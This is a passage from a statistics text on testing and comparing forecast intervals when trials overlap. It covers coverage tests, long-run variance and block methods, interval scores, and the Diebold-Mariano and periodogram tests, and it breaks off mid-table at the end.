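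In the running example, the subsamples are the 20 sets described earlier (13 with eight trials and seven with seven), and the analyst tests each at the level 0.0025. Correct 68 percent intervals contain all eight outcomes with probability 0.046, which is 18 times the level. The test can therefore never detect excess coverage, and even a forecaster who issued infinitely wide intervals would pass. If the intervals contain every outcome in a subsample, the result is significant only when the subsample has at least 16 trials, which requires 80 years of outcomes after the first estimation window. For 90 percent intervals, the minimum is 57 trials, or 285 years.

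The test detects overly narrow intervals only in extreme cases. It rejects if a subsample of eight contains at most one hit, which has a probability of 0.0020 under correct coverage, or if a subsample of seven contains none, which has a probability of 0.0003. These probabilities add up to 2.8 percent across all the subsamples, so nearly half of the permitted 5 percent goes unused because the counts are coarse. If the true coverage is only 36 percent, a subsample of eight has a 15 percent chance of containing at most one hit. Having 20 subsamples raises the overall chance of rejection, but by less than if they were independent, because neighbouring subsamples share almost all their data.

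Diebold and colleagues acknowledged that splitting the trials into subsamples is inefficient, but they expected little loss of power with the huge data sets of high-frequency finance. With 5,000 daily origins and a 20-day horizon, each subsample has 250 trials.

In a short sample, the analyst can instead fix one starting date in advance and test only that subsample, at the full 5 percent level. With eight trials, the test rejects correct coverage if there are two or fewer hits. The probability of this is 1.6 percent if coverage is correct and 40 percent if true coverage is 36 percent. Eight hits out of eight are significant only if the analyst decided beforehand to test only for excess coverage.

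### Estimating the long-run variance

An analyst who wants to use all the trials can estimate how dependent the hits are and adjust the standard error. The test statistic is

t = (p̂ − p) / √(Ŝ/P), with Ŝ = γ(0) + 2 Σ w(k) γ(k),

where γ(k) is the sample autocovariance of the hits at lag k, the sum runs from 1 to some maximum lag L, and w(k) is a weight. The hits of correct intervals are correlated up to lag h − 1, so L should be at least 19 here. Giving every lag a weight of 1 matches the theory but can produce a negative variance. The popular Bartlett weights, w(k) = 1 − k/(L + 1), rule that out by shrinking the autocovariances, most of all at long lags.

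In the running example, the correct variance is 9.1 times the binomial variance. Bartlett weights with L = 19 reduce this multiple to 7.3, even if the analyst knows every autocovariance exactly. Estimating the autocovariances lowers it further, to about 6 on average, mainly because the analyst measures deviations from the sample's own hit rate, which follows the sample's slow swings. The standard error is then roughly a fifth too small, and a nominal 5 percent test rejects correct intervals more than 10 percent of the time.

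Since the hypothesis specifies the mean of the hits, the analyst can measure deviations from p instead of p̂, which raises the average multiple to about 7. Knüppel does the same in a related test, but notes that subtracting the sample mean, though it causes more false rejections, gives better power once the thresholds are adjusted for them. A larger L reduces the shrinkage but makes the estimate noisier.

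A simpler approach is to divide the trials into B consecutive blocks, average the hits in each block, and treat the block averages as independent observations. If the blocks are long compared with the range of the dependence between trials, their averages are nearly uncorrelated and roughly normal. The test statistic is (p̂ − p) / (s/√B), where s is the standard deviation of the block averages. Its threshold comes from Student's t distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the noise in a variance estimated from few blocks.

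The next table shows how far empirical coverage must fall in the running example before each version of the test rejects 68 percent coverage at the 5 percent level. For the versions with blocks, the last column uses the typical estimated standard error.

| Version of the test | Threshold for t | Rejects below a coverage of about |
|---|---|---|
| Hits treated as independent | 1.96 | 61% |
| True long-run variance known | 1.96 | 46% |
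| Seven blocks of 20 trials | 2.45 | 43% |
| Three blocks of 51 trials | 4.30 | 22% |

Seven blocks are a reasonable compromise here. With blocks of 20, neighbouring averages are still correlated, which makes the estimated standard error about 12 percent too small, but the higher threshold keeps false rejections near 6 percent. Three blocks would be long enough to avoid this correlation, but the test would then reject only extremely poor methods.

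Simulation avoids the large-sample approximations. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, use a Monte Carlo method from Dufour. To get the p-value, the analyst generates M values of the statistic from a model in which the hypothesis is true, counts how many are at least as extreme as the observed value, adds one, and divides by M + 1. They simulate independent hits, but when trials overlap, the analyst should simulate the series itself and run the whole rolling test on each simulated history. The simulated hits then have the right dependence, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate it.

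For a coverage of 55 percent, simulating histories with independent normal growth and a known mean would give a p-value of about 0.25. This result depends on how realistic the simulated series are, so it is worth repeating the test with some autocorrelation and with changing volatility. If plausible models lead to different conclusions, the data are insufficient to choose between those conclusions.

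### Block sums and whole distributions

Dumitrescu and colleagues designed their own test to find clusters of misses that Christoffersen's table overlooks, because the table only considers neighbouring trials. They count the misses in blocks of N successive trials. If the hits are independent and the coverage is right, each count y has a binomial distribution with miss probability α = 1 − p. They then calculate polynomials in y whose means are zero under that distribution. The first is

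(Nα − y) / √(Nα(1 − α)),

which checks the average number of misses. The second checks whether the counts vary as much as binomial counts should, and clusters of misses make them vary more. For each polynomial, the test adds up its values over the blocks, squares the sum and divides by the number of blocks. The total over m polynomials has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom.

The polynomial test works well for one-step forecasts. In simulations, returns had changing volatility, and each day's loss limit was set from the last 250 returns, a common method that adapts slowly. Losses should have exceeded the limit 5 percent of the time. With 250 days of forecasts and blocks of 25, the test with two polynomials detected this method's slow adaptation in 52 percent of samples, against 34 percent for Christoffersen's combined test. With 1,500 days, the figures were 97 and 50 percent.

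The formula assumes that the polynomials have a known variance and no correlation between blocks. Dumitrescu and colleagues mention that an analyst can use an estimated long-run covariance matrix instead. For overlapping trials, this corrects the test only for the first polynomial, whose mean is zero whenever average coverage is right. The second polynomial's mean is not zero when hits are dependent, and a better variance estimate cannot correct that. In the running example, the count of misses in a block of 20 trials has 7.3 times the binomial variance, so the second polynomial has a mean of about 4.5 even if the intervals are correct. With the first polynomial alone, the test is essentially the square of the t-test above.

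Their application to the S&P 500 and Nikkei indices includes forecasts up to ten days ahead and uses the version of the test for independent hits. Assuming independence is less of a problem if the target is the return on a single day, because daily returns are nearly uncorrelated. For average returns over ten days, the same test would reject correct intervals.

Knüppel tests the whole forecast distribution, which says more about each outcome than a hit does. Each outcome is converted into its percentile u in the distribution forecast for it, so a 68 percent equal-tailed interval contains the outcomes with u between 0.16 and 0.84. If the forecasts are correct, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The rescaled value √12 (u − ½) then has a mean of 0, a mean square of 1, a mean cube of 0 and a mean fourth power of 1.8. The test compares the sample averages of these powers with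 their correct values. Writing D for the vector of differences and Ω for its estimated long-run covariance matrix, the statistic is

P × D′ Ω⁻¹ D,

which has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are powers in the test. Overlap changes only Ω, because the correct averages are the same whether or not the outcomes are dependent. The method therefore avoids the difficulty with the second polynomial.

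Knüppel recommends versions of the test that use u itself and treat odd and even powers as uncorrelated. In simulations with strongly persistent outcomes (an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9), the version using all four powers rejected correct forecasts in 7.3 percent of samples of 200 observations, against a nominal 5 percent. That was the largest excess among the recommended versions. With 50 observations, these versions often rejected correct forecasts less than 1 percent of the time. When Knüppel first converted u into a normal variable, as many studies do, the tests with four powers rejected correct forecasts in 13 to 35 percent of samples of 200, depending on the persistence.

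The tests had little power in small, persistent samples. With 50 observations and a forecast mean that was wrong by half a standard deviation, the most powerful test in the comparison detected the error only 11 percent of the time. When the forecast standard deviation was two thirds of the true one, the version with two powers needed more than 100 observations to reject such forecasts noticeably more often than correct ones, and the version with four needed more than 200.

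The running example has 153 trials, with errors even more persistent than these. Using percentiles also helps less than one might expect, because a percentile keeps the sign of the error, and overlap makes the sign more persistent than the size. A test of the average percentile therefore has only about eight effective trials, compared with 17 for a test of hits.

### The distribution of realized coverage

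Zhai and colleagues derive the large-sample distribution of coverage for a method that sets its interval width from past errors. The forecaster trains a model on separate data, never updates it, and sorts the absolute errors of its next n forecasts. The error ranked (n + 1)p, rounded up, becomes the half-width of every interval over the following m periods. Realized coverage is the share of those m outcomes that fall inside their intervals.

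Two averages determine how far it departs from p. To a close approximation, the departure equals the average of the hits minus p over the m test periods, less the same average over the n earlier periods, both calculated as if the forecaster had known the correct width. The earlier average enters with a minus sign because an unusually calm calibration period makes the chosen width too small, and coverage then falls. If dependence fades quickly enough, the two averages are nearly uncorrelated in large samples, and

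√(nm/(n + m)) × (realized coverage − p)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(cov), the long-run variance of the hits. The standard error of realized coverage is therefore σ(cov) √(1/n + 1/m).

To estimate σ(cov), Zhai and colleagues divide the hits of the calibration period into non-overlapping blocks, compute the variance of the block averages, and multiply it by the block length. Their blocks are n^(2/3) long, so 512 observations give eight blocks of 64. They tested this method on the two models of changing volatility described earlier, ARCH and stochastic volatility, with correct 90 percent intervals and tests at the 5 percent level.

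| Method | ARCH, n = 512 | Stochastic volatility, n = 512 | ARCH, n = 524,288 | Stochastic volatility, n = 524,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence ignored | 14% | 31% | 16% | 32% |
| Block estimate, normal threshold | 11% | 13% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Block estimate, t threshold | 4.8% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |

Each entry is the share of samples in which the test rejected the correct intervals. More data do not improve the test that ignores dependence. The t threshold works with as few as eight blocks, about as many as the running example allows, but these blocks were long compared with the dependence in the hits.

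### Block sampling under long memory

When dependence fades slowly enough, the long-run variance is infinite, so no estimate of it can give a valid standard error. In the most persistent cases, realized coverage does not approach a normal distribution. Zhai and colleagues therefore estimate the whole distribution of realized coverage from shorter stretches of the calibration data, a method called block sampling.

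1. Choose a block length b, such as n to the power 2/3.
2. At every possible starting date, set the interval width from b successive errors, and measure coverage over the stretch that follows. The ratio of the two lengths is the same as in the full test.
3. Record how far each of these coverages is from p.
4. Estimate the strength of the memory from how quickly the variance of sums of errors grows when the length of the sum doubles.
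5. Use that estimate to rescale the recorded departures from length b to length n.
6. Reject if the departure in the actual test lies outside the central 95 percent of the rescaled ones.

They compared this method with two standard corrections: a Bartlett estimate of the long-run variance and a bootstrap that resamples blocks of data. The errors were normal, and their correlation at lag k fell as the power of k shown in the first column below. The other columns show how often a nominal 5 percent test rejected correct intervals.

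| Decay of correlation | Observations for each purpose | Block sampling | Long-run variance | Block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k^−0.8 | 4,096 | 8.9% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| k^−0.8 | 1,048,576 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| k^−0.5 | 4,096 | 10.1% | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| k^−0.5 | 1,048,576 | 4.3% | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| k^−0.2 | 4,096 | 13.9% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| k^−0.2 | 1,048,576 | 5.65% | 43.8% | 44.4% |

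With the slowest decay, the standard corrections get worse as the sample grows, because each additional observation lowers their estimate of the uncertainty while the true uncertainty hardly shrinks. Block sampling brings the rejection rate close to 5 percent, but only in very large samples. With 4,096 observations the rate is still nearly 14 percent, so block sampling does not fix a test with 153 trials.

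The New England electricity data illustrate the difference. Zhai and colleagues took day-ahead forecasts of hourly demand, used 2023 data to remove errors that recur by hour, weekday type and season, and set the half-width at 549 megawatts based on the 2024 errors. In 2025, the 90 percent intervals contained 7,987 of 8,758 outcomes, or 91.2 percent. If the hours were independent, coverage should lie between 89.1 and 90.9 percent, so the intervals would seem too wide, with a p-value below 0.01. Block sampling gave a range of 84.4 to 93.5 percent and a p-value of 0.56.

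They consider the second result more credible, and the persistence of the errors supports this view. All 280 overlapping windows they examined pointed to long memory. But even a full year of hourly data can establish little, because the range is wide enough that a realized coverage of 86 percent would also have passed. About 330 independent hours for setting the interval width and another 330 for the test would have given a range just as wide.

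None of this carries over directly to a rolling test, because the theory assumes stationary data and a predictor trained once, on data independent of the calibration and test periods. Zhai and colleagues leave predictors that are updated on the same series to future work. When outcomes soon enter later estimation windows, as they do in a rolling test, the factor 1/n + 1/m no longer describes the effect of estimation error. If memory is short and R is fixed, the analyst can use Giacomini and White's approach, which needs no separate correction for refitting. If memory is long, applying block sampling to the recorded hits is a plausible but unproven approximation.

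### Expected coverage and the coverage of the next stretch

All these tests concern expected coverage, the method's average coverage over many possible histories. Someone about to use the intervals may care more about how many of the next few outcomes will fall inside them. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2023) separate these two targets in *Uncertainty Intervals for Prediction Errors in Time Series Forecasting* for any average loss, such as average squared error. This distinction also applies to coverage if the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.

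A simulation study shows what happens when an analyst confuses a model's expected error with its actual average error over the next several observations. In each of 500 simulations, the study fitted a regression with AR(1) noise (coefficient 0.5) to the last 40 of 1,000 observations and estimated its average error over the next 20. It first used forward cross-validation, which averages the errors from a rolling test and forms an interval from their ordinary standard error. The resulting 90 percent intervals contained the expected error in 78 percent of simulations, but contained the actual average error over the next 20 observations in only 12.8 percent.

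Treating dependent errors as independent lowers coverage from 90 to 78 percent, a well-known effect. The much larger shortfall comes from using a confidence interval for an average as a prediction interval. A longer test narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce how much the next 20 errors vary.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues pair the method's recent validation error at many past dates with its average error over the stretch that followed, using stretches as long as the future one. A quantile regression on these pairs estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the later error for a given validation error. The percentiles at the latest validation error give the range for the future stretch. In the simulations, these ranges had about the intended 90 percent coverage. Xu and colleagues also prove that the coverage is right in large samples for stationary series whose long-run averages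 settle down.

In the running example, suppose the 68 percent intervals are correct and the forecaster issues one in each of the next 20 quarters. Their realized coverage has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, because their targets overlap heavily and the intervals tend to succeed or fail together. Only eight hits in 20 forecasts would not be unusual. Even over the next 100 quarters, the standard deviation is still 14 points.

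If the forecaster must instead rely on the rolling test, whose standard error is 11 points, the uncertainty about the next 20 intervals rises only from 28 to about 30 points. A longer history would therefore considerably improve the estimate of expected coverage but hardly reduce the uncertainty about the next five years.

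## Scoring width and comparing methods

A forecaster can achieve correct coverage without knowing anything about the series. Suppose that at each forecast origin she chooses at random, issuing the whole number line with probability 90 percent and an empty interval otherwise. These intervals have 90 percent coverage, and their hits are independent of one another and of the data. Tests of average coverage and of independence therefore cannot detect the problem, even though the intervals are useless. To compare methods, an analyst needs a measure that also accounts for width.

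### The interval score

The usual measure is the interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972. For an interval from l to u, an outcome y and a nominal coverage of 1 − a, the score is

(u − l) + (2/a)(l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/a)(y − u) if y is above u.

An interval's score is its width plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval, 2/a times the distance from the outcome to the nearer limit. Here a is the intended miss rate, so the multiplier is 6.25 for 68 percent intervals and 20 for 90 percent intervals. Lower scores are better, and an interval covering the whole number line has an infinite score.

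Suppose the forecast for average growth is normal with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The 68 percent interval runs from about 1 to 3 percent, and the 90 percent interval from about 0.36 to 3.64 percent.

| Outcome | Score of the 68% interval | Score of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (both hit) | 2 | 3.28 |
| 0 (both miss) | 2 + 6.25 × 1 = 8.25 | 3.28 + 20 × 0.36 = 10.48 |

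Scores at different nominal levels are not comparable, because the multiplier differs.

The multiplier makes it best, on average, to report the true quantiles. Suppose the forecaster raises the upper limit by a small amount δ. The width costs δ more in every case, but the charge falls by (2/a)δ whenever the outcome is above u. The expected score therefore changes by

δ [1 − (2/a) × P(y > u)].

Raising the upper limit u lowers the expected score if the chance of an outcome above u is more than a/2, and lowering u does so if that chance is less than a/2. The best upper limit therefore leaves a probability of exactly a/2 above it. By the same argument, the best lower limit leaves a/2 below it, so the best interval is the equal-tailed one.

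Winkler's interval score is the sum of two quantile scores, one for each limit. Other scores also have their lowest expected value at the true quantiles, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that Winkler's is essentially the only one that treats both sides alike and does not change when the limits and the outcome all shift by the same amount. They also warn about scoring forecasts of counts. If the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the 80 percent intervals 1 to 2 and 0 to 3 both have an expected score of 3, although they cover 80 and 100 percent of outcomes respectively.

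For normal errors, a correct 68 percent interval has an expected score of 3.04 times the standard deviation of the forecast error. The expected score changes slowly around this minimum. An interval of half the correct width covers only 38 percent of outcomes, but its expected score is just 14 percent higher. In the running example, the interval that omits the 1/R term covers 63.6 percent, and its expected score is only 0.4 percent above the minimum. A method with better centres can therefore easily have a lower score than a well-calibrated method even when its intervals are clearly too narrow, which is a good reason to report coverage next to the score.

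### The dispute over miscalibrated intervals

Askanazi and colleagues consider a researcher who receives two long records of intervals and knows their nominal coverage, but not which quantiles the forecasters were aiming for. If both records have correct coverage, the standard advice is to prefer the shorter intervals. If coverage is too low in both, the standard advice is to reject both, which leaves them unranked.

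They ask a loss function to meet two conditions. First, it should trade width against coverage sensibly, and its expected value should be lowest for the shortest interval with correct coverage. Second, the researcher should be able to calculate it without knowing the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles. They find that none of the common loss functions meets both conditions in general.

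A loss that penalises width and gives a fixed reward for a hit can favour a worthless interval just when uncertainty is high, a problem known as Casella's paradox. Suppose the loss is 0.2 times the width, minus 1 for a hit. For a normal outcome with a standard deviation of 1, the correct 90 percent interval has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3.29 − 0.9, or −0.24. A single point has no width and almost never hits, so its expected loss is 0 and the interval scores better. If the standard deviation doubles, the interval's expected loss rises to 0.42 and the single point scores better. A smaller penalty for width would help, but the right penalty depends on the unknown distribution.

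Penalizing lost coverage directly has a similar problem. For a normal distribution, cutting coverage from 95 to 94 percent shortens the interval by about 4 percent, so with a smaller penalty the cut would improve the score. At 68 percent, losing one point of coverage shortens the interval by only about 2 percent. The right penalty therefore depends on both the coverage level and the distribution.

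The interval score avoids Casella's paradox, but it is lowest for the equal-tailed interval, which is not the shortest one if the distribution is skewed. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with a strongly skewed distribution between 0 and 1 and a nominal coverage of 75 percent. The shortest correct interval is 0.13 long and has an expected score of 0.29. A badly placed interval is 0.19 long and covers only 70 percent, yet its expected score is better, at 0.26. The shortest interval scores worse because it leaves all the remaining 25 percent in the upper tail. They conclude that forecasters might do better to publish whole distributions instead of intervals, since good scores exist for distributions.

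Brehmer and Gneiting trace the problem to the shortest interval itself, since for many realistic classes of distributions no score can have its minimum there. Their proof mixes two distributions. Under the first, 68 percent of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest between 2 and 5, so the shortest 68 percent interval is 0 to 1. Under the second, the 68 percent is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the shortest interval is 0 to 2. Any mixture of the two also has 0 to 2 as its shortest interval, however small the share of the second.

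Suppose a suitable score existed. Under the first distribution, 0 to 1 would have a strictly lower expected score than 0 to 2. Expected scores change smoothly with the mixing weight, so 0 to 1 would still score better after adding a tiny share of the second distribution. But the shortest interval would then be 0 to 2, so 0 to 2 would have to score better, which is a contradiction. Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result well beyond this example, but they leave open the case of distributions with positive density everywhere, such as mixtures of normals.

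In a rolling test, the objection of Askanazi and colleagues matters little, because the analyst builds the intervals and can make them all equal-tailed. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the equal-tailed interval is also the shortest. The objection matters more for published intervals of unknown construction and for studies that deliberately issue the shortest intervals. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) issues the shortest intervals and reports their coverage and average length separately.

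### Width relative to the spread of all outcomes

Raw widths are hard to compare across series in different units. Dividing a method's median width by the spread of the whole series, for example the distance between its 16th and 84th percentiles, cancels the units. But a relative width of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that the method removes 40 percent of the uncertainty.

That reading is wrong for persistent series. A persistent series drifts slowly, so its values over 70 years are spread far more widely than its possible values five years after any given date. For a quarterly AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.99, the correct interval for the value 20 quarters ahead has a relative width of 0.58 in a very long sample. An interval centred on the latest value, with its width set to give correct coverage, has a relative width of 0.60, so almost all of the apparent skill comes from knowing the latest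 value.

In the running example, the natural comparison for average growth is the spread of 20-quarter averages. If growth is independent across quarters, a forecaster who knows its true distribution gets a relative width of 1.00, and one who estimates the mean from 100 quarters gets 1.10. Judged by relative width, a naive forecast of a persistent series therefore looks far better than an ideal forecast of growth.

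For a random walk, relative width also depends on sample length, because the full-sample spread grows with the sample. The correct 20-quarter interval has a relative width of about 0.66 in a sample of 272 quarters and about half that in one four times as long, although the forecasts are equally good. The full-sample spread also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1971 knew how far interest rates would later rise and fall.

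In *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, a paper on the risk of low growth, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023) mention a measure of length for one-sided intervals that uses a similar reference point. It is the average distance between the forecast limit and the 1st percentile of the whole series. They consider it less informative than coverage.

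A fairer benchmark is a simple interval issued at the same origin from the same data. For a persistent series, it could be centred on the latest value, with a width based on past 20-quarter changes. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the method's average interval score to the benchmark's, and it has no units. In the running example, if the series is stable, correct intervals from a 100-quarter window have a skill score of 11 percent relative to correct intervals from a 40-quarter window.

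Skill scores need a margin of error too. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, compare two models of US growth, inflation and interest rates, one with parameters that change over time. The estimated skill of this more flexible model is 15 percent at the shortest horizon and declines at longer ones. Allowing for dependence between forecasts roughly doubles the width of the 90 percent confidence band. A band that holds for all horizons at once is even wider, and shows a significant improvement only up to the third quarter.

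### The Diebold-Mariano test

To test whether two methods differ in expected score, the analyst applies both at the same origins and subtracts one score from the other. Write d(t) for the score of method A minus the score of method B at origin t, and d̄ for the average over P trials. The test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995 uses

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/P), with ω̂² = γ(0) + 2 [γ(1) + ... + γ(h − 1)],

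where γ(k) is the sample autocovariance of the differences at lag k. If the expected scores are equal and the sample is large, DM is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. Under Giacomini and White's view, with a fixed rolling window, the result applies to the two methods including their estimation error.

As with hits, the sum stops at lag h − 1, but score differences can stay correlated beyond that lag. Part of each difference is the gap between the two interval widths, which both forecasters know at the origin and which may change slowly.

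*Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) applies the test to interval scores on 1,448 dates and warns that a non-significant result is not evidence of equal performance. This warning applies even more to a test with 153 overlapping trials.

Small samples cause trouble mainly through ω̂². A standard correction multiplies DM by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P]

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. In the running example the factor is 0.87. The correction offsets some of the bias in ω̂², but cannot help when ω̂² is negative and the statistic does not exist.

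Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often ω̂² is negative by simulating pairs of equally accurate forecasts and comparing their squared errors. For uncorrelated errors and a horizon of six periods, it was negative in 42 percent of samples of 8 forecasts, 22 percent of samples of 16 and 2 percent of samples of 64. In a simulation based on a study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts 12 quarters ahead, it was negative about a third of the time. With eight forecasts per period of horizon, about the same ratio as in the running example, it was negative at most 3 percent of the time.

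The obvious fixes also have faults. The next table shows how often a nominal 10 percent test wrongly rejected equal accuracy when errors were strongly correlated and the horizon was six periods.

| Treatment of the variance | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative estimate counts as a rejection | 45% | 28% | 19% | 14% |
| Negative estimate counts as no rejection | 9% | 16% | 16% | 14% |
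| Bartlett weights throughout | 47% | 31% | 24% | 19% |
| Periodogram, more waves | 24% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Periodogram, fewer waves | 10% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

Diebold and Mariano suggested the first treatment, expecting negative estimates to be rare. Bartlett weights avoid negative estimates but lead to false rejections even more often.

### The periodogram alternative

The last two rows use a method that Coroneo and Iacone developed and describe again in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2025). The method estimates the long-run variance from the slow movements in the score differences. The analyst measures how strongly the differences follow waves that complete exactly 1, 2, ..., m cycles over the test period. Each wave's strength is its periodogram value, which cannot be negative because it is a squared quantity. The average of the m values, multiplied by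 2π, estimates the long-run variance.

An average of so few values is noisy, so the threshold comes from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Harvey and colleagues set m to the cube root of the number of forecasts, rounded down, or to the fourth root for the version with fewer waves.

The periodogram test also had good power at long horizons. With 16 forecasts six periods ahead, uncorrelated errors and one method's error variance seven times the other's, it detected the difference in 63 percent of samples. The test that treats negative estimates as non-rejections detected it in 44 percent, after Harvey and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to equalise false rejections. For one-period forecasts, the original test with the small-sample correction had more power, at 82 percent against 66 percent for the periodogram test. These results favour the original test for targets that don't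 overlap and the periodogram test for those that do.

In the running example, the two rules give m = 5 and m = 3, with thresholds of 2.23 and 2.45 at the 5 percent level. Five is too many because the fifth wave's period, 31 quarters, is not long compared with a 20-quarter average. If the score differences have the autocorrelation 1 − k/20, averaging five waves underestimates the variance by about 40 percent, and the test rejects equal accuracy in roughly 12 percent of cases. With three waves, the estimate is about 20 percent too low and the rejection rate is roughly 7 percent.

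Coroneo and Iacone also show that every version of the test breaks down when the differences are so persistent that they behave almost like a random walk within the sample. The test first loses power and then starts to reject equal accuracy spuriously. Naive benchmarks often cause such persistence. Coroneo and Iacone compare an autoregression for euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 percent and with a rolling average. Both benchmarks make long runs of errors in the same direction, and the autoregression's advantage is not statistically significant even at short horizons where the benchmarks are less accurate. It can therefore be harder to show that a forecast beats a poor benchmark than a good one. They suggest checking the differences for a unit root before running the test, although this check is weak in a short sample.

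### When misses are few

Interval scores are also difficult to compare because most of the information is in the misses. Coelho (2026) points out in *Comparing tail forecasts* that when both intervals contain the outcome, the difference in scores is the difference in widths. If one interval lies inside the other, the narrower one scores better in every trial until it misses.

The score is useful for ranking methods with different centres, but it is poor at detecting a small error in width. In the running example, the interval that omits the 1/R term has the same centre as the correct one but is 0.042σ narrower. The narrower interval has the lower score in at least 64 percent of trials, by 0.042σ each time it hits. When both miss, which happens in 32 percent of trials, its score is higher by 0.090σ. On average its score is worse by only 0.003σ. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power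 would take about 3,600 independent trials, whereas a coverage test would need about 900 to detect the shortfall from 68 to 63.6 percent.

With few misses, the test tends to favour the narrower interval whether or not it is better. Coelho simulated 99 percent intervals with equal expected scores over 250 independent trials. A two-sided 5 percent test should favour the narrower interval in 2.5 percent of samples, but it did so in 12 percent with normal errors and 19 percent with fat-tailed ones. The rate was more than twice the nominal 2.5 percent in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses.

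The small-sample correction and the periodogram version changed these rates by at most 1.5 points, because they correct the variance estimate and the problem here is skewness. The narrower interval has many small gains and a few large losses. A bootstrap version largely solved this problem. It resamples the trials many times, recalculates the statistic each time and takes its thresholds from the resulting distribution, which reflects the skewness. The rate was then at most 3.6 percent in all but the hardest case, where it was 6.4 percent.

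Eight separate targets should produce, on average, between two and three misses at the 68 percent level and fewer than one at 90 percent. Overlapping trials produce more misses, but these come in runs. The bootstrap would therefore have to resample blocks of at least 20 consecutive trials. It is unlikely to work well either, because 153 trials contain at most seven separate blocks of that length.

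### Removing the effect of estimation

An analyst can compare two models, in West's sense, with the test by Demetrescu and colleagues. It slides a window along the loss differences, averages them at each position and takes the largest average in absolute value. The window is so short that estimation error hardly matters. The threshold comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many nearly independent values.

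Their simulations compare forecasts by squared error, testing at a nominal level of 5 percent. With 100 observations for the first fit and 200 forecasts, the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test rejected equal accuracy in 4.5 percent of samples when the forecasters used least squares, so it needed no correction. When they used instrumental variables, a method for predictors that are correlated with the model's errors, the ordinary test rejected in 40 percent of samples and the new test in 11 percent. Across all the sample sizes for that design, the highest rejection rates were 46 percent for the ordinary test and 19 percent for the new one.

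The new test can also detect short periods when one forecaster was better, which an overall average hides. In the paper's application, professional forecasters outperform simple statistical methods mainly in recessions.

Their theory covers the quantile score for a single forecast. The interval score adds two of these, so an extension seems plausible, but they do not prove one. A more basic problem is that no stretch length works in the running example, because the stretches must be short compared with 153 trials yet long compared with the 20 quarters over which the differences are correlated.

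### Comparing conditional coverage

Someone who cares mainly about coverage, such as a bank regulator, may want to compare methods by how close their coverage stays to the nominal level in different conditions. Corradi and colleagues designed a test for this. For each origin, they estimate the chance of a hit given the values of all the models' predictors. The estimate is an average of hits that gives more weight to origins where the predictors were similar. They then subtract the nominal coverage, apply a loss such as the square, and compare the two models' average losses. A model whose intervals cover too much in expansions and too little in recessions has a high loss even if its overall coverage is right.

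Critical values come from a bootstrap, because the usual normal approximation fails when the two models produce the same intervals. Corradi and colleagues apply the test to the lower tail of US growth, using a benchmark model based on an index of financial conditions. No rival was significantly better for quarterly GDP, but some were for monthly industrial production at a horizon of one quarter, which the researchers attribute to the larger sample.

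The comparison does not account for width. The random intervals from the start of this section cover 90 percent of outcomes whatever the predictors are, so their loss would be zero. Corradi and colleagues note that coverage can fail to rule out uninformative forecasts when the nominal level is close to 0 or 1, and they suggest also using the interval score for two-sided intervals.

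## Intervals built from past rolling errors

A forecaster can also use the errors from a rolling test to set the width of the next interval. She applies her method at many past origins, collects the errors at horizon h, and adds their quantiles to the new forecast. These errors include the effects of estimation error and of a wrong model, which the usual formulas leave out. But if the sample contains only a few target periods that don't overlap, the overlap among the rest affects the interval as well as the test.

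### Quantiles of past errors

Williams and Goodman introduced this method in 1971, as Lee and Scholtes (2013) recount in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*. The method has four steps in the running example.

1. At each origin from 100 to 252, forecast average growth over the next 20 quarters from the last 100, and record the outcome minus the forecast.
2. Sort the 153 errors and find their 16th and 84th percentiles.
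3. At quarter 272, forecast average growth over the next 20 quarters.
4. Add the two percentiles to this forecast to get the limits of the 68 percent interval.

If the percentiles are −0.7 and 1.1 percentage points and the new forecast is 2 percent, the interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 percent. Its centre is above the forecast because past forecasts tended to be too low.

Lee and Scholtes prove that such intervals have the right average coverage in large samples, even if the forecasting model is wrong. The series must be stationary and the estimation window must have a fixed length. With an expanding window, early errors contain more estimation error than the next forecast will. The result holds even if the errors are correlated, because the sample quantiles still approach the true ones.

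To test the method in small samples, Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations and used estimation windows of 30. This left 90 past errors at one step ahead and 81 at ten steps. The table gives the coverage of 80 percent intervals for a single future value.

| Series and forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Past errors, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
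| AR(1), correct model | 79% | 78% | 74% | 73% |
| AR(1), forecast as a random walk | 80% | 78% | 92% | 76% |
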